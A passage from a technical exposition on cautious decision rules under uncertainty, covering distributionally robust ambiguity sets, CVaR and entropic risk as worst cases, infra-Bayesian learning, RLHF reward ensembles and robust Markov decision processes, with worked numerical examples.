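is never above that amount. The average of the curve depends only on the mean and variance of demand. It equals 100 − (20² + 20²)/80 = 90, so no distribution in the set can give lower expected sales. In general, the search for the worst distribution becomes a search for the highest curve of this kind, which standard software can usually carry out. Conditions on third and higher moments generally make the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

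A set defined only by the mean and variance of demand includes implausible distributions, such as one in which demand is never between 80 and 120. Records could rule out many of these, but the set doesn't use that information. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, mention the criticism that moment sets give overly conservative decisions. The set also doesn't account for errors in the mean and variance unless the designer lets these vary too.

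### Balls around the records

A ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance r of a reference, which is often the recorded frequencies. The chi-squared ball measures distance by Σ (q − p)²/p. Unless the ball is so large that some probability would become negative, the worst expected payoff in it is

mean − √(r × variance)

For a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, the worst expected payoff is

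max over θ > 0 of [ −θ · ln E_P[exp(−X/θ)] − θr ]

so a search over distributions becomes a search for one number. That number is the price θ from Hansen and Sargent's rule. The soft rule fixes the price for all actions, while the hard ball fixes the distance and lets the price differ from one action to another.

The payoffs in the 100 trials of B have a mean of 7 and a variance of 171. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the chi-squared ball needs a radius of 1.645²/100 = 0.0271 for about 95% confidence. The worst expected payoff is then 7 − √(0.0271 × 171) = 4.85. A KL ball needs half that radius for the same confidence.

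| Set | Highest chance of losing 50 | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies only | 5.0% | 7.0 |
| Chi-squared ball | 8.6% | 4.85 |
| KL ball | 9.0% | 4.6 |
| Exact interval | 10.2% | 3.9 |

The radii of the two balls are based on a large-sample approximation, which is rough with only five recorded losses, so the exact interval is safer.

A more serious flaw of both KL and chi-squared balls is that every distribution in them gives zero probability to any outcome missing from the records. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives this as a reason to measure distance differently. For example, 100 trials of the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses 2,990 will probably all be wins. A ball of any radius around those results contains only the distribution that always pays 10.

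Swapping the two distributions, so that the distance is KL(P, Q), closes this gap. At the same radius, the ball then includes distributions that put up to 1.3% of their probability on unrecorded outcomes. If the designer knows that a loss of 2,990 is possible, the gamble's score drops from 10 to about −30. But neither version works as a confidence set when outcomes vary continuously. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that KL balls around the records then contain the true distribution with probability zero.

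Their alternative, the Wasserstein distance, is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Turning a certain payoff of 10 into the true gamble means moving 0.001 of the probability by 3,000, so the distance is 3. A Wasserstein ball of radius 3 around the distribution of the 100 wins therefore contains the true gamble. The lowest expected payoff in the ball is 7, which here equals the gamble's true value.

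A Wasserstein ball allows small errors in many outcomes or large errors in a few, and its distributions can include outcomes that nobody has recorded. It excludes distributions in which much of the probability has moved a long way. This makes sense only if the distance between outcomes reflects how easily one could have occurred in place of the other.

To find the worst distribution, one sets a price λ per unit of effort. For N recorded outcomes z₁ to z_N, a payoff function f and a radius ε, the worst expected payoff is

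max over λ ≥ 0 of [ (1/N) · Σ min over z of ( f(z) + λ|z − zᵢ| ) − λε ]

For each record, the inner minimum gives the most damaging place to move it, after accounting for that penalty on distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that for many useful payoff functions the problem reduces to a convex programme of finite size, and often to a linear one. One exception is a loss that grows with the square of an unbounded outcome. The worst case is then infinitely bad at any positive radius, because a tiny probability can be moved far enough to make the expected loss arbitrarily large without exceeding the radius.

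### A lower bound on the true value

Suppose an ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. When it does, no action's true expected value can be below its lowest expected value in the set. For the chosen action, that lowest value is therefore, with 95% confidence, a lower bound on the true expected value.

When one unknown distribution determines the payoffs of all the actions, as demand does for every possible order, the bound holds for all of them at once. It can fail only if the true distribution lies outside the set, even when the search covers a million order sizes, so it protects against the optimizer's curse. Separate bounds for each action do so only if their margins grow with the number of actions.

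Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius for which a Wasserstein ball has this property. For N records of m uncertain quantities and an allowed failure probability β, it is

ε = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2))

once N is large enough, with a slightly different formula when m is 2. Halving the radius takes four times as many records for one quantity and 1,024 times as many for ten.

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how heavy the true distribution's tails are. Someone who has seen 100 wins and no losses cannot work them out from those records, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about how bad the unseen outcomes can be. Even when the constants are known, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the resulting radius larger than necessary and recommend choosing the radius by testing decisions on held-out or resampled records. A radius chosen this way is less conservative, but the proof no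 longer applies to it, and a disaster missing from all the records cannot influence the choice.

A set may still be useful when it is too small to be a confidence set. Chen and Paschalidis describe fitting a line to data in which the recorded values of input i may be wrong by a total of up to cᵢ. Minimising the worst-case error is the same as minimising the ordinary error plus Σ cᵢ|βᵢ|, where βᵢ is the weight on input i. Statisticians already used such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. Kuhn and colleagues review similar results for balls whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Such a ball acts as a penalty about the size of the sampling error.

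### B wins, and its disaster remains

Maximin over the four models picks B, and so does a pessimistic rule with a large enough penalty. All four models give B the same 5% chance of losing 50, so maximin averages over that chance instead of guarding against it.

If the set included a model in which B's chance of loss was above 8.3%, B's expected payoff under that model would be below 5, and the system would choose A. The exact interval for 100 trials reaches 10.2%, so a system with only those trials would choose A. With enough trials to confirm the 5% chance of loss, it would return to B. The rule avoids B only while its odds are uncertain, however large the loss.

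### Choosing the set

Maximin ignores how likely each model is. If the fourth model had a probability of one in a million, C would have an expected value of almost exactly 14 and would still score −6. The choice also depends on which models the list includes. Without the fourth model, C wins with a score of 14. Adding a fifth model to the original four, in which B has an expected payoff of 0, makes A win, even if nothing in the records supports the new model.

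One reply is to put the ambiguity set around the models' probabilities, so that likely models count for more. Suppose the reference distribution gives each of the four models 25%, and the ambiguity set is a KL ball around it. If q is the highest probability in the ball for the fourth model, C scores 14 − 20q. With a radius of zero, the rule averages over the models and C scores 9. At a radius of about 0.025, q reaches 35% and B overtakes C. At 1.39, the ball includes certainty in the fourth model, and the rule becomes full maximin. If the reference gave the fourth model only 1%, B would not overtake C until the radius reached about 0.97.

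Another option is to discard the least likely models. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent adds models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then plans for the worst of them. Both options require someone to choose a number, and if the set is too large, the agent gives up good actions for little protection. Advocates can answer that a single prior is harder to justify than a range. An expected-value maximiser has to decide whether the fourth model's probability is above or below 35%, because the choice between C and B depends on it, while someone using a set can leave that question open.

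The shape of the set of plausible models also matters when a system acts many times. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) note in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning can be NP-hard unless the worst transition probabilities can be chosen independently for each state.

### Learning with sets: infra-Bayesianism

A maximin agent can also fail to discover that a model is wrong. It rejects C because of the fourth model, so it never collects the data on C that could test that model. Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is an attempt to combine worst-case evaluation with learning. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent learns from experience which hypotheses hold.

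A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a closed, convex set of distributions that represents a belief. Such sets are useful when the world is too complicated for any of the agent's models. For example, a slot machine's chance of paying 1 might change daily for reasons nobody can model, but always be at least 0.5. If a Bayesian's models all assume a fixed chance, they are all wrong. An infra-Bayesian can use the hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.5 but otherwise unconstrained, which is true and is enough to guarantee an average payout of 0.5.

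*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works this out for repeated choices among several arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and on every round an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret is the shortfall from the best payoff the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. Kosoy gives an algorithm for hypotheses with a roughly linear structure and proves an upper bound on its regret.

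This standard is fairly lenient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the agent competes with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the slot machine actually paid 70% of the time, an agent that earned 0.5 per round by some other means would have no regret.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies infra-Bayesian theory to agents in small, finite problems. Its basic objects have a probability part and an offset. In the theory, the offset can carry the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

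An agent that can choose repeatedly must try C to have low regret under every hypothesis, because C yields 14 under three of the four models. The agent is cautious about what each hypothesis leaves unspecified, but it experiments to decide between hypotheses. This prevents it from getting stuck without learning, but, like an adaptive Bayesian policy, it benefits only if it survives its experiments.

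## Where the cautious rules coincide and where they differ

The pessimistic, risk-sensitive and robust rules were proposed for different reasons, but most of them calculate an expected payoff after moving some probability towards bad results. They differ mainly in whether they move the probabilities of outcomes, of models, or of both.

### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR at level α equals the lowest expected payoff over all distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. If p(x) is the original probability of payoff x and q(x) is the new one, then

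CVaR(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X], where q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every x

The average is lowest when the probabilities of the worst outcomes are raised to their limits, starting with the very worst, until they total 1. All the probability is then on the worst fraction α of outcomes, so the lowest average is the average over that fraction. For B at the 10% level, the chance of losing 50 can rise tenfold, from 5% to 50%. The remaining 50% goes to the payoff of 10, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20, which is B's CVaR.

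*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) explains that a risk measure is coherent if and only if it equals the lowest expected value over some closed, convex set of distributions. Such a minimum is superadditive because the worst distribution for X + Y cannot give X or Y an expected value below its own minimum. The combined gamble is therefore worth at least the sum of the two.

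Someone who cares only about the worst tenth of outcomes therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares about the average but suspects that any probability could be ten times too low. They start to disagree as data accumulate. After a million trials of B, the second person knows that the chance of loss, estimated at 5%, is at most about 5.05%, so they value B at 6.97, while the first person still values it at −20.

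Both reasons for caution can apply at once. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) shows that if each true probability may be up to K times its estimate, the worst-case CVaR at level α equals the ordinary CVaR at level α/K. With K = 1.5, B's chance of loss can rise to 7.5%, so its worst-case CVaR at the 10% level is −35, the same as its ordinary CVaR at the 6.7% level.

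Similar conversions exist for sets based on total variation, chi-squared or KL divergence. A theorem in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the search over distributions with a search over two numbers. If the set limits how much each probability can rise, the theorem gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, where one of the two numbers is the target y.

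### Entropic risk as a worst case with a price

Entropic risk is the score that Hansen and Sargent's rule gives, with θ as the price per unit of KL divergence from the reference distribution P, so here a smaller θ means more caution. The derivation takes three lines. Let Z be the average of exp(−X/θ) under P, and define a distribution Q\* that tilts P towards low payoffs:

q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(−x/θ) / Z

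Taking logarithms and rearranging gives x = θ · ln(p(x)/q\*(x)) − θ · ln Z. Substituting this into the opponent's objective gives

E_Q[X] + θ · KL(Q, P) = −θ · ln Z + θ · KL(Q, Q\*)

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q equals Q\*, so the minimum is −θ · ln Z, the formula for entropic risk. For B with θ = 20, the tilt raises the chance of loss from 5% to 51% and lowers the expected payoff to −20.8. The penalty adds back 17.4, so B scores −3.4.

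More generally, a measure equals a worst case with some penalty if and only if it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and a convexity condition, which requires a blend of two gambles to be worth at least the same blend of their values. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves that this equivalence also holds in Markov decision processes when the measure applies at every step.

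A fixed limit on the KL divergence gives a different measure, entropic value-at-risk. Ni and Lai give the limit as ln(1/α). At the 10% level, B's chance of loss can then rise to about 89%, and its value is −43.

### Confidence margins as worst cases

A lower confidence bound is also a worst case, because subtracting the margin from an action's recorded average gives the same value as assuming the worst model consistent with the data. If the recorded average is 0.6 and the margin is 0.012, the data are consistent with any true average from 0.588 to 0.612, and the bound is the lowest of these, 0.588.

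In problems with many steps, a system can penalise its estimates or plan against a set of plausible transition models. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare two sets of this kind. One is large enough to contain the true model with high probability. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of records of the order of

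S² · C\* / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

where S is the number of states and C\* measures how poorly the records cover the best policy. This is S/(1 − γ) times more than the best penalty methods need, or 10,000 times more with 100 states and γ = 0.99.

The other set of models is smaller and may exclude the true model. Its worst-case value only has to be a lower bound on the true value, or very nearly one. This is much easier to achieve than including the true model, because errors in the probabilities of, say, a hundred next states matter only through their effect on one average. With this set, the number of records required matches that of the best penalty methods when ε is small. The larger set needs more records because it includes models that would barely change the decision, not because planning against a worst case itself requires more.

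Some offline methods have no explicit penalty and choose only among recorded actions. Ni and colleagues prove that these methods also plan for a worst case, in which every unrecorded action earns the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, such an action is worth −100.

Subtracting a penalty does not always give the exact worst-case value. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Derman and Mannor (2020) study a Wasserstein ball around the models estimated from separate episodes. They show that the worst case lies between the average value across these models and that average minus a penalty proportional to the ball's radius. Subtracting the penalty is therefore safe but may be too cautious. Their general upper bound on the penalty is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising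 γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 110 but the largest possible value by only 10.

### One formula for combining an ensemble

Engineers who train language models from human feedback often use several reward models and combine their scores. Common choices are to average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the entropic formula. For K scores r₁ to r_K, it is

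−θ · ln[ (1/K) · Σ exp(−rᵢ/θ) ]

As θ grows, moving probability becomes too expensive and the result approaches the average. As θ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score. For values of θ in between, the formula can be expanded as

average − variance/(2θ) + (third central moment)/(6θ²) − …

If the scores have a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero and the variance penalty is exact. For other distributions it is an approximation, and the four models of C are an example of how far off it can be. Their scores have an average of 9 and a variance of 75.

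| θ | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.61 | 8.63 |
| 20 | 6.85 | 7.13 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −3.23 | −9.75 |
| 1 | −4.61 | −28.50 |

For θ of 5 or more, the variance penalty is too lenient because it doesn't account for the fact that the models' disagreement about C comes from one very low prediction. For θ below about 2.5, it gives C a value under −6, which is lower than any of the four models predicts, so no weighting of the models could produce it. This can happen because a variance penalty violates monotonicity, one of the conditions in the theorem that Zhang and colleagues use, and so doesn't correspond exactly to any worst case.

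Hahami and colleagues illustrate this flaw with an ensemble in which eight models score an answer highly and two do not. They still recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They argue from theory and report no experiments, so they explain what each choice assumes but not which works best.

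The mathematics doesn't determine whether to be cautious either. Hahami and colleagues show that a common Bayesian treatment of reward-maximising policies leads to the same formula with both minus signs reversed. This version raises the value of uncertain actions. At θ = 20, C's value is 10.6 instead of 6.85.

### Outcomes, models or both

The larger difference between the rules is what they apply to. A measure can apply to outcomes alone, by scoring the action within each model and averaging the scores. It can apply to models alone, by taking each model's expected payoff and scoring the spread across models. Or it can apply to both together, by pooling every outcome of every model, weighted by its overall probability. The table shows the results for the three actions.

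| Rule | Applied to | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | both | 5 | 7 | 9 | C |
| CVaR at 10% | outcomes | 5 | −20 | 9 | C |
| Entropic risk, θ = 10 | outcomes | 5 | −20.5 | 9 | C |
| Average minus one standard deviation | models | 5 | 7 | 0.3 | B |
| Worst case | models | 5 | 7 | −6 | B |
| CVaR at 10% | models | 5 | 7 | −6 | B |
| Entropic risk, θ = 10 | models | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | B |
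| CVaR at 10% | both | 5 | −20 | −6 | A |
| Entropic risk, θ = 10 | both | 5 | −20.5 | 4.5 | A |

CVaR at 10% and entropic risk can each pick any of the three actions, depending on whether they are applied to outcomes, models or both. The cautious rules choose the same action when they are applied to the same thing. Each rule protects only against the uncertainty it is applied to, so a rule applied only to outcomes misses the model that gives C a value of −6, and one applied only to models misses B's 5% chance of losing 50.

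Changing the degree of caution does not remove this difference. When CVaR applies to both model uncertainty and chance, it picks A at levels below about 56% and C at higher levels, but never B. Only a rule that is more cautious about model uncertainty than about chance picks B. One argument for such a rule is that searching for the highest value exploits errors in the models, while known odds contain no such errors. One argument against it is that knowing the odds does not reduce the loss for someone who takes B once and loses 50.

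It can be unclear what a penalty applies to. The total variance of an ensemble's predictions is the average variance within the models plus the variance of their means. This is 171 + 0 for B and 0 + 75 for C. With a penalty of 0.05 times the total variance, B scores −1.55 and C scores 5.25, so the rule picks C. If the penalty uses only the variance of the means, B scores 7 and C still scores 5.25, so the rule picks B. Ni and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted such penalties as covering chance, ignorance or both.

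Rigter and colleagues designed their algorithm, 1R2R, to account for both uncertainty in the learned models and randomness in outcomes. It draws possible next states from an ensemble of world models and trains the policy mostly on the worst of them. In a one-step example with learned models, maximising the average outcome selected an action outside the data. Among recorded actions, the one at 0.4 on the action scale had the best average, but its outcomes varied widely. Maximising CVaR at 10%, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, selected a steadier action at −0.35.

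"One Risk to Rule Them All" also tests its method, 1R2R, without risk aversion and with a single world model instead of an ensemble. In a currency-trading task with random exchange rates, the average result over the worst 10% of runs was 64.0 for the full method, 61.3 with a single model and 31.4 without risk aversion. Most of the risk in this task came from the exchange rates themselves, so the ensemble added little. In simulated robot tasks with no randomness, risk aversion could help only by avoiding actions whose outcomes the models disagreed on, and removing either part made training unstable on some datasets. These results come from five training runs per task, with settings tuned in the true environment.

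Pooling the two kinds of uncertainty has a drawback when outcomes are very noisy. If the outcomes and the models' means are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_E, Rigter and colleagues' formula for CVaR at 10% subtracts about

1.755 · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

from the average (when value rises one for one with the predicted state). With no outcome noise, a σ_E of 1 costs an action 1.755. With a σ_A of 10, the same model uncertainty adds only 0.09 to the penalty. A search over many noisy actions could then still favour those that the models overrate.

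The alternative is to guard against each danger separately. The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) plans against a set of environments around the one estimated from the records, and also subtracts a penalty for error in the estimated values. For a hospital, the set could allow for next year's patients differing from last year's, and the penalty for having few records of last year's. More records would shrink the penalty, but the set would have to stay the same size because next year's patients could still differ.

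## Whether caution can be planned one step at a time

A doctor treating a patient over many months cannot list every possible course of events and compare whole plans. The Bellman equation makes such long problems manageable by working backwards from the end and settling each choice separately. But it relies on a property of averages that most cautious criteria lack. A system that uses one of these criteria in the equation may switch plans halfway through, or optimise something other than what its designer intended.

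### Why averages allow backward planning

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, splits a policy's expected return according to the first state:

E[X] = Σ p(s) · E[X | s]

Here p(s) is the chance of starting in state s, and E[X | s] is the average return from there. The average can be split the same way at every later step. Raising one state's average without lowering the others never lowers the overall average, so a planner can choose the best action in each state without considering what would have happened in other states.

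CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, does not split this way. Suppose a fair coin pays 100 on heads. Tails leads to a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 12 or losing 8. A system that uses CVaR at 50% values the two options as follows.

| Time of judgement | Certain 0 | Gamble | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0 | 2 | Gamble |
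| After tails | 0 | −8 | Certain 0 |

Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that follows tails, so the system values the gamble at its average of 2. After tails, the worst half is only the loss of 8, so the system now prefers the other option, even though its plan already allowed for tails. Economists call this reversal time inconsistency.

The best choice after tails even depends on the reward heads would have given. If that reward were 5 instead of 100, the gamble's CVaR before the toss would be −1.5, and the system would prefer the certain 0 both then and after tails.

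Inconsistency can lead a system to give up some of its payoff to restrict its own later choices. Before the toss, this system would give up almost 2 to have the certain 0 removed from its later options, because it expects to choose the 0 if it remains available.

A planner that maximises the expected utility of the total never makes such a reversal, but it usually has to keep track of the reward so far. With exponential utility, and so with entropic risk, it can ignore past rewards. Since exp(−(x + y)/θ) equals exp(−x/θ) · exp(−y/θ), past rewards multiply the utility terms of all the options by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged. At θ = 10, the gamble is worth −2.3 after tails, so the system rejects it then, as it does before the toss. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under mild conditions, entropic risk and the plain average are the only measures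 of a total payoff's distribution that are consistent over time.

### Holding to a target set at the start

One remedy is to plan once and keep to the plan. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes this practical, because for a fixed target y the best policy for CVaR is the one with the lowest average shortfall below y. A planner can work backwards through that average if it knows the reward so far as well as the state. The method, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011, has three steps:

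1. Choose a target y.
2. Working backwards, find the action with the lowest average shortfall for every combination of state and reward so far.
3. Repeat for other targets, and keep the one for which y minus the average shortfall divided by α is highest.

In the coin example, suppose the target is 12. After tails, the certain 0 falls short by 12, while the gamble falls short by 0 or 20, an average of 10. The planner picks the gamble, which gives a value of 12 − (0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 2. With a target below 8, the planner would pick the certain 0, and the value would be at most 0.

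The resulting policy doesn't need to remember the whole history. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that, for the risk measures it studies, the best policy never randomises and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of policy with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the algorithm tries every starting budget on a grid, keeps the best, and adjusts the remaining budget after each reward.

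The extra variable slows planning because it is continuous and may have no natural limits. Luo and Delage add that in this enlarged problem every reward before the last step is zero, so a learning system gets little guidance. Like many practical methods, theirs searches among policies that depend only on the current state. Training these policies on the returns of whole episodes avoids the reversal, because the system never recalculates CVaR midway. However, the policies cannot adjust to the reward collected so far.

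Keeping to the plan also means accepting the gamble after tails, although someone recalculating at that point would reject it. This is reasonable for an operator who cares about the distribution of totals across many runs. A patient on the tails branch may well object that the 100 is no longer available, so it cannot make up for a loss of 8.

### Applying the measure at every step

Another remedy is to apply the risk measure anew at each step. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. It replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a risk measure ρ, which applies to the random next state s′:

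V(s) = max over a of ρ[ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

In the coin example, the planner values the choice after tails at 0. The CVaR at 50% of getting either 100 or 0 is also 0, and the system takes the certain 0, as planned. Researchers call such a measure nested or dynamic. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning for planetary rovers, contrasts it with a static measure of the cumulative cost. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply static ones repeatedly.

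But nesting changes the objective. Suppose a system wins or loses 1 on each of ten fair coin tosses. The static CVaR of the total at the 50% level is about −2.5. The nested CVaR is −10, because it counts only the loss at each step. The chance of losing all ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, so the nested rule guards against the worst 0.1% of outcomes here, even though its 50% level suggests the worst half.

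Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain loss of 30 or to a gamble that loses 100 one time in five and otherwise nothing. At α = 50%, the static CVaR is −44 and the nested CVaR is −40. A designer who nests CVaR therefore can't read α as the share of worst total outcomes that the system averages over.

### A shortcut that overstates safety

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tried to keep the static objective without tracking the reward. Their method tracks a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. It builds on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler for the CVaR of a fixed policy. If CVaR(X; α) is the CVaR of X at level α, then

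CVaR(X; α) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR(X | s′; α · ξ(s′))

Each factor ξ(s′) multiplies the probability of next state s′. The factors lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. In the coin example, the worst case doubles the probability of tails, so the risk level after tails becomes 0.5 × 2, or 100%. CVaR at 100% is the plain average, so a system that keeps to its plan takes the gamble.

Chow and colleagues put the choice of action inside this formula to get a Bellman equation for every combination of state and risk level. They claimed that solving it gives the best policy for all starting risk levels at once, and many later algorithms relied on this claim.

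*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method of Chow and colleagues can fail however finely one divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, α is 50% and the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the choice is between a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives a reward of 10. Choosing the gamble gives a CVaR of −14 and choosing the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

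The error comes from reversing the order in which the planner and an imagined opponent move. CVaR is a worst case, so the opponent should see the policy before deciding how much probability to put on the first state. In the Bellman equation, the planner instead chooses an action after seeing the opponent's weight.

| Opponent's weight on the first state | Value with the gamble | Value with the certain 0 | Better of the two |
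|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Against a fixed policy, the opponent can push the value down to that policy's minimum, which is −14 or 0 depending on the policy. If the planner can respond, the opponent cannot push the value below 4. At the weight that gives 4, the two actions tie, so the method may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value this method gives a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the running risk level is best for every starting risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each level of caution.

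Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues' result doesn't affect methods that track the reward accumulated so far. A similar method works for VaR, because VaR can be written as a maximum over the weights instead of a minimum. The planner and the imagined opponent then both maximize, so the order in which they choose does not matter. Ni and Lai still recommended Chow and colleagues' algorithm for robust CVaR problems in 2024, so their claims of optimality need the same caution.

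### The robust Bellman equation

Planning is also difficult when the transition probabilities are unknown. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them. For general sets, even finding the worst transition probabilities for one fixed policy is NP-hard, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*. The best policy may also have to be randomised and depend on the whole history.

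In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to avoid these difficulties with an assumption called rectangularity. In its strictest form, (s, a)-rectangularity, every state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of possible probabilities, and the opponent may choose from each set regardless of the choices elsewhere. The worst case can then go inside the Bellman equation:

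V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

Each update still multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. There is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that if linear inequalities define each set, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a fixed policy's worst-case value reaches a threshold.

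In the worn-machine example from the introduction to the Bellman equation, running the machine earns 4 a day, repairing it is worth 9, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the daily chance of a breakdown, estimated from the records, is 30%. Running the machine every day is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 10.8, which is better than repair. If the set allows any chance from 10% to 50%, the robust equation uses 50%, as in the original example, so the owner repairs the machine.

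The set can also include information about which probabilities are likely. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown probabilities as random, with a distribution that is only partly known. If the unknowns in different states are independent, a policy's expected return depends only on their averages, and backward planning still works. Suppose the machine's breakdown chance has at least a 90% probability of being between 25% and 35%, and is never above 50%. Its highest possible average is 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 50% = 36.5%. At that average, running the machine every day is worth 9.3, and the owner runs it.

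### A coin that changes its bias

Rectangularity is a strong assumption because it lets the worst model change from step to step. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, either 0.2 or 0.8. A player bets on heads for the first toss and tails for the second, and each winning bet pays 1. The expected total is 1 whichever bias the coin has, since it is 0.2 + 0.8 in the first case and 0.8 + 0.2 in the second.

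A rectangular opponent can choose a 0.2 chance of heads for the first toss and a 0.8 chance for the second. Each bet then wins with probability 0.2, so the worst-case expected total is 0.4. Under the robust rule, a certain 0.9 is therefore better than the two bets, even though the bets have a higher expected value whichever bias the coin has.

Yu and Xu distinguish between models in which the unknown probabilities stay fixed and models in which they can change at every visit to a state. They find the fixed version statistically attractive but hard to solve, so they use the changing version. If conditions change between visits, as they might for a machine exposed to the weather, the rectangular opponent is more plausible.

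A rectangular set can be too cautious even when the unknowns are unrelated. Suppose a route passes through 100 states once each, and the errors in their estimated rewards are independent and have the same normal distribution. Subtracting a 95% margin from each estimate lowers the total ten times as much as subtracting a 95% margin from the sum, because independent errors partly cancel.

Nested risk measures have this problem too. Chow and colleagues cite Takayuki Osogami's result that a nested coherent measure equals a worst case over a rectangular set. In the ten coin tosses, nested CVaR at 50% lets the opponent double the chance of losing at every toss, from 50% to 100%. Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR limits the opponent over the whole sequence, so at 50% the factors by which it changes the probabilities along any path can multiply to at most 2.

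### Linked actions and randomised policies

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose probabilities separately for each state, but its choices for different actions within a state can be linked. For example, Ho and colleagues limit the total deviation across a state's actions, so the more the opponent worsens one action, the less it can worsen the others. This usually reduces excess caution, but the best policy may have to randomise between actions.

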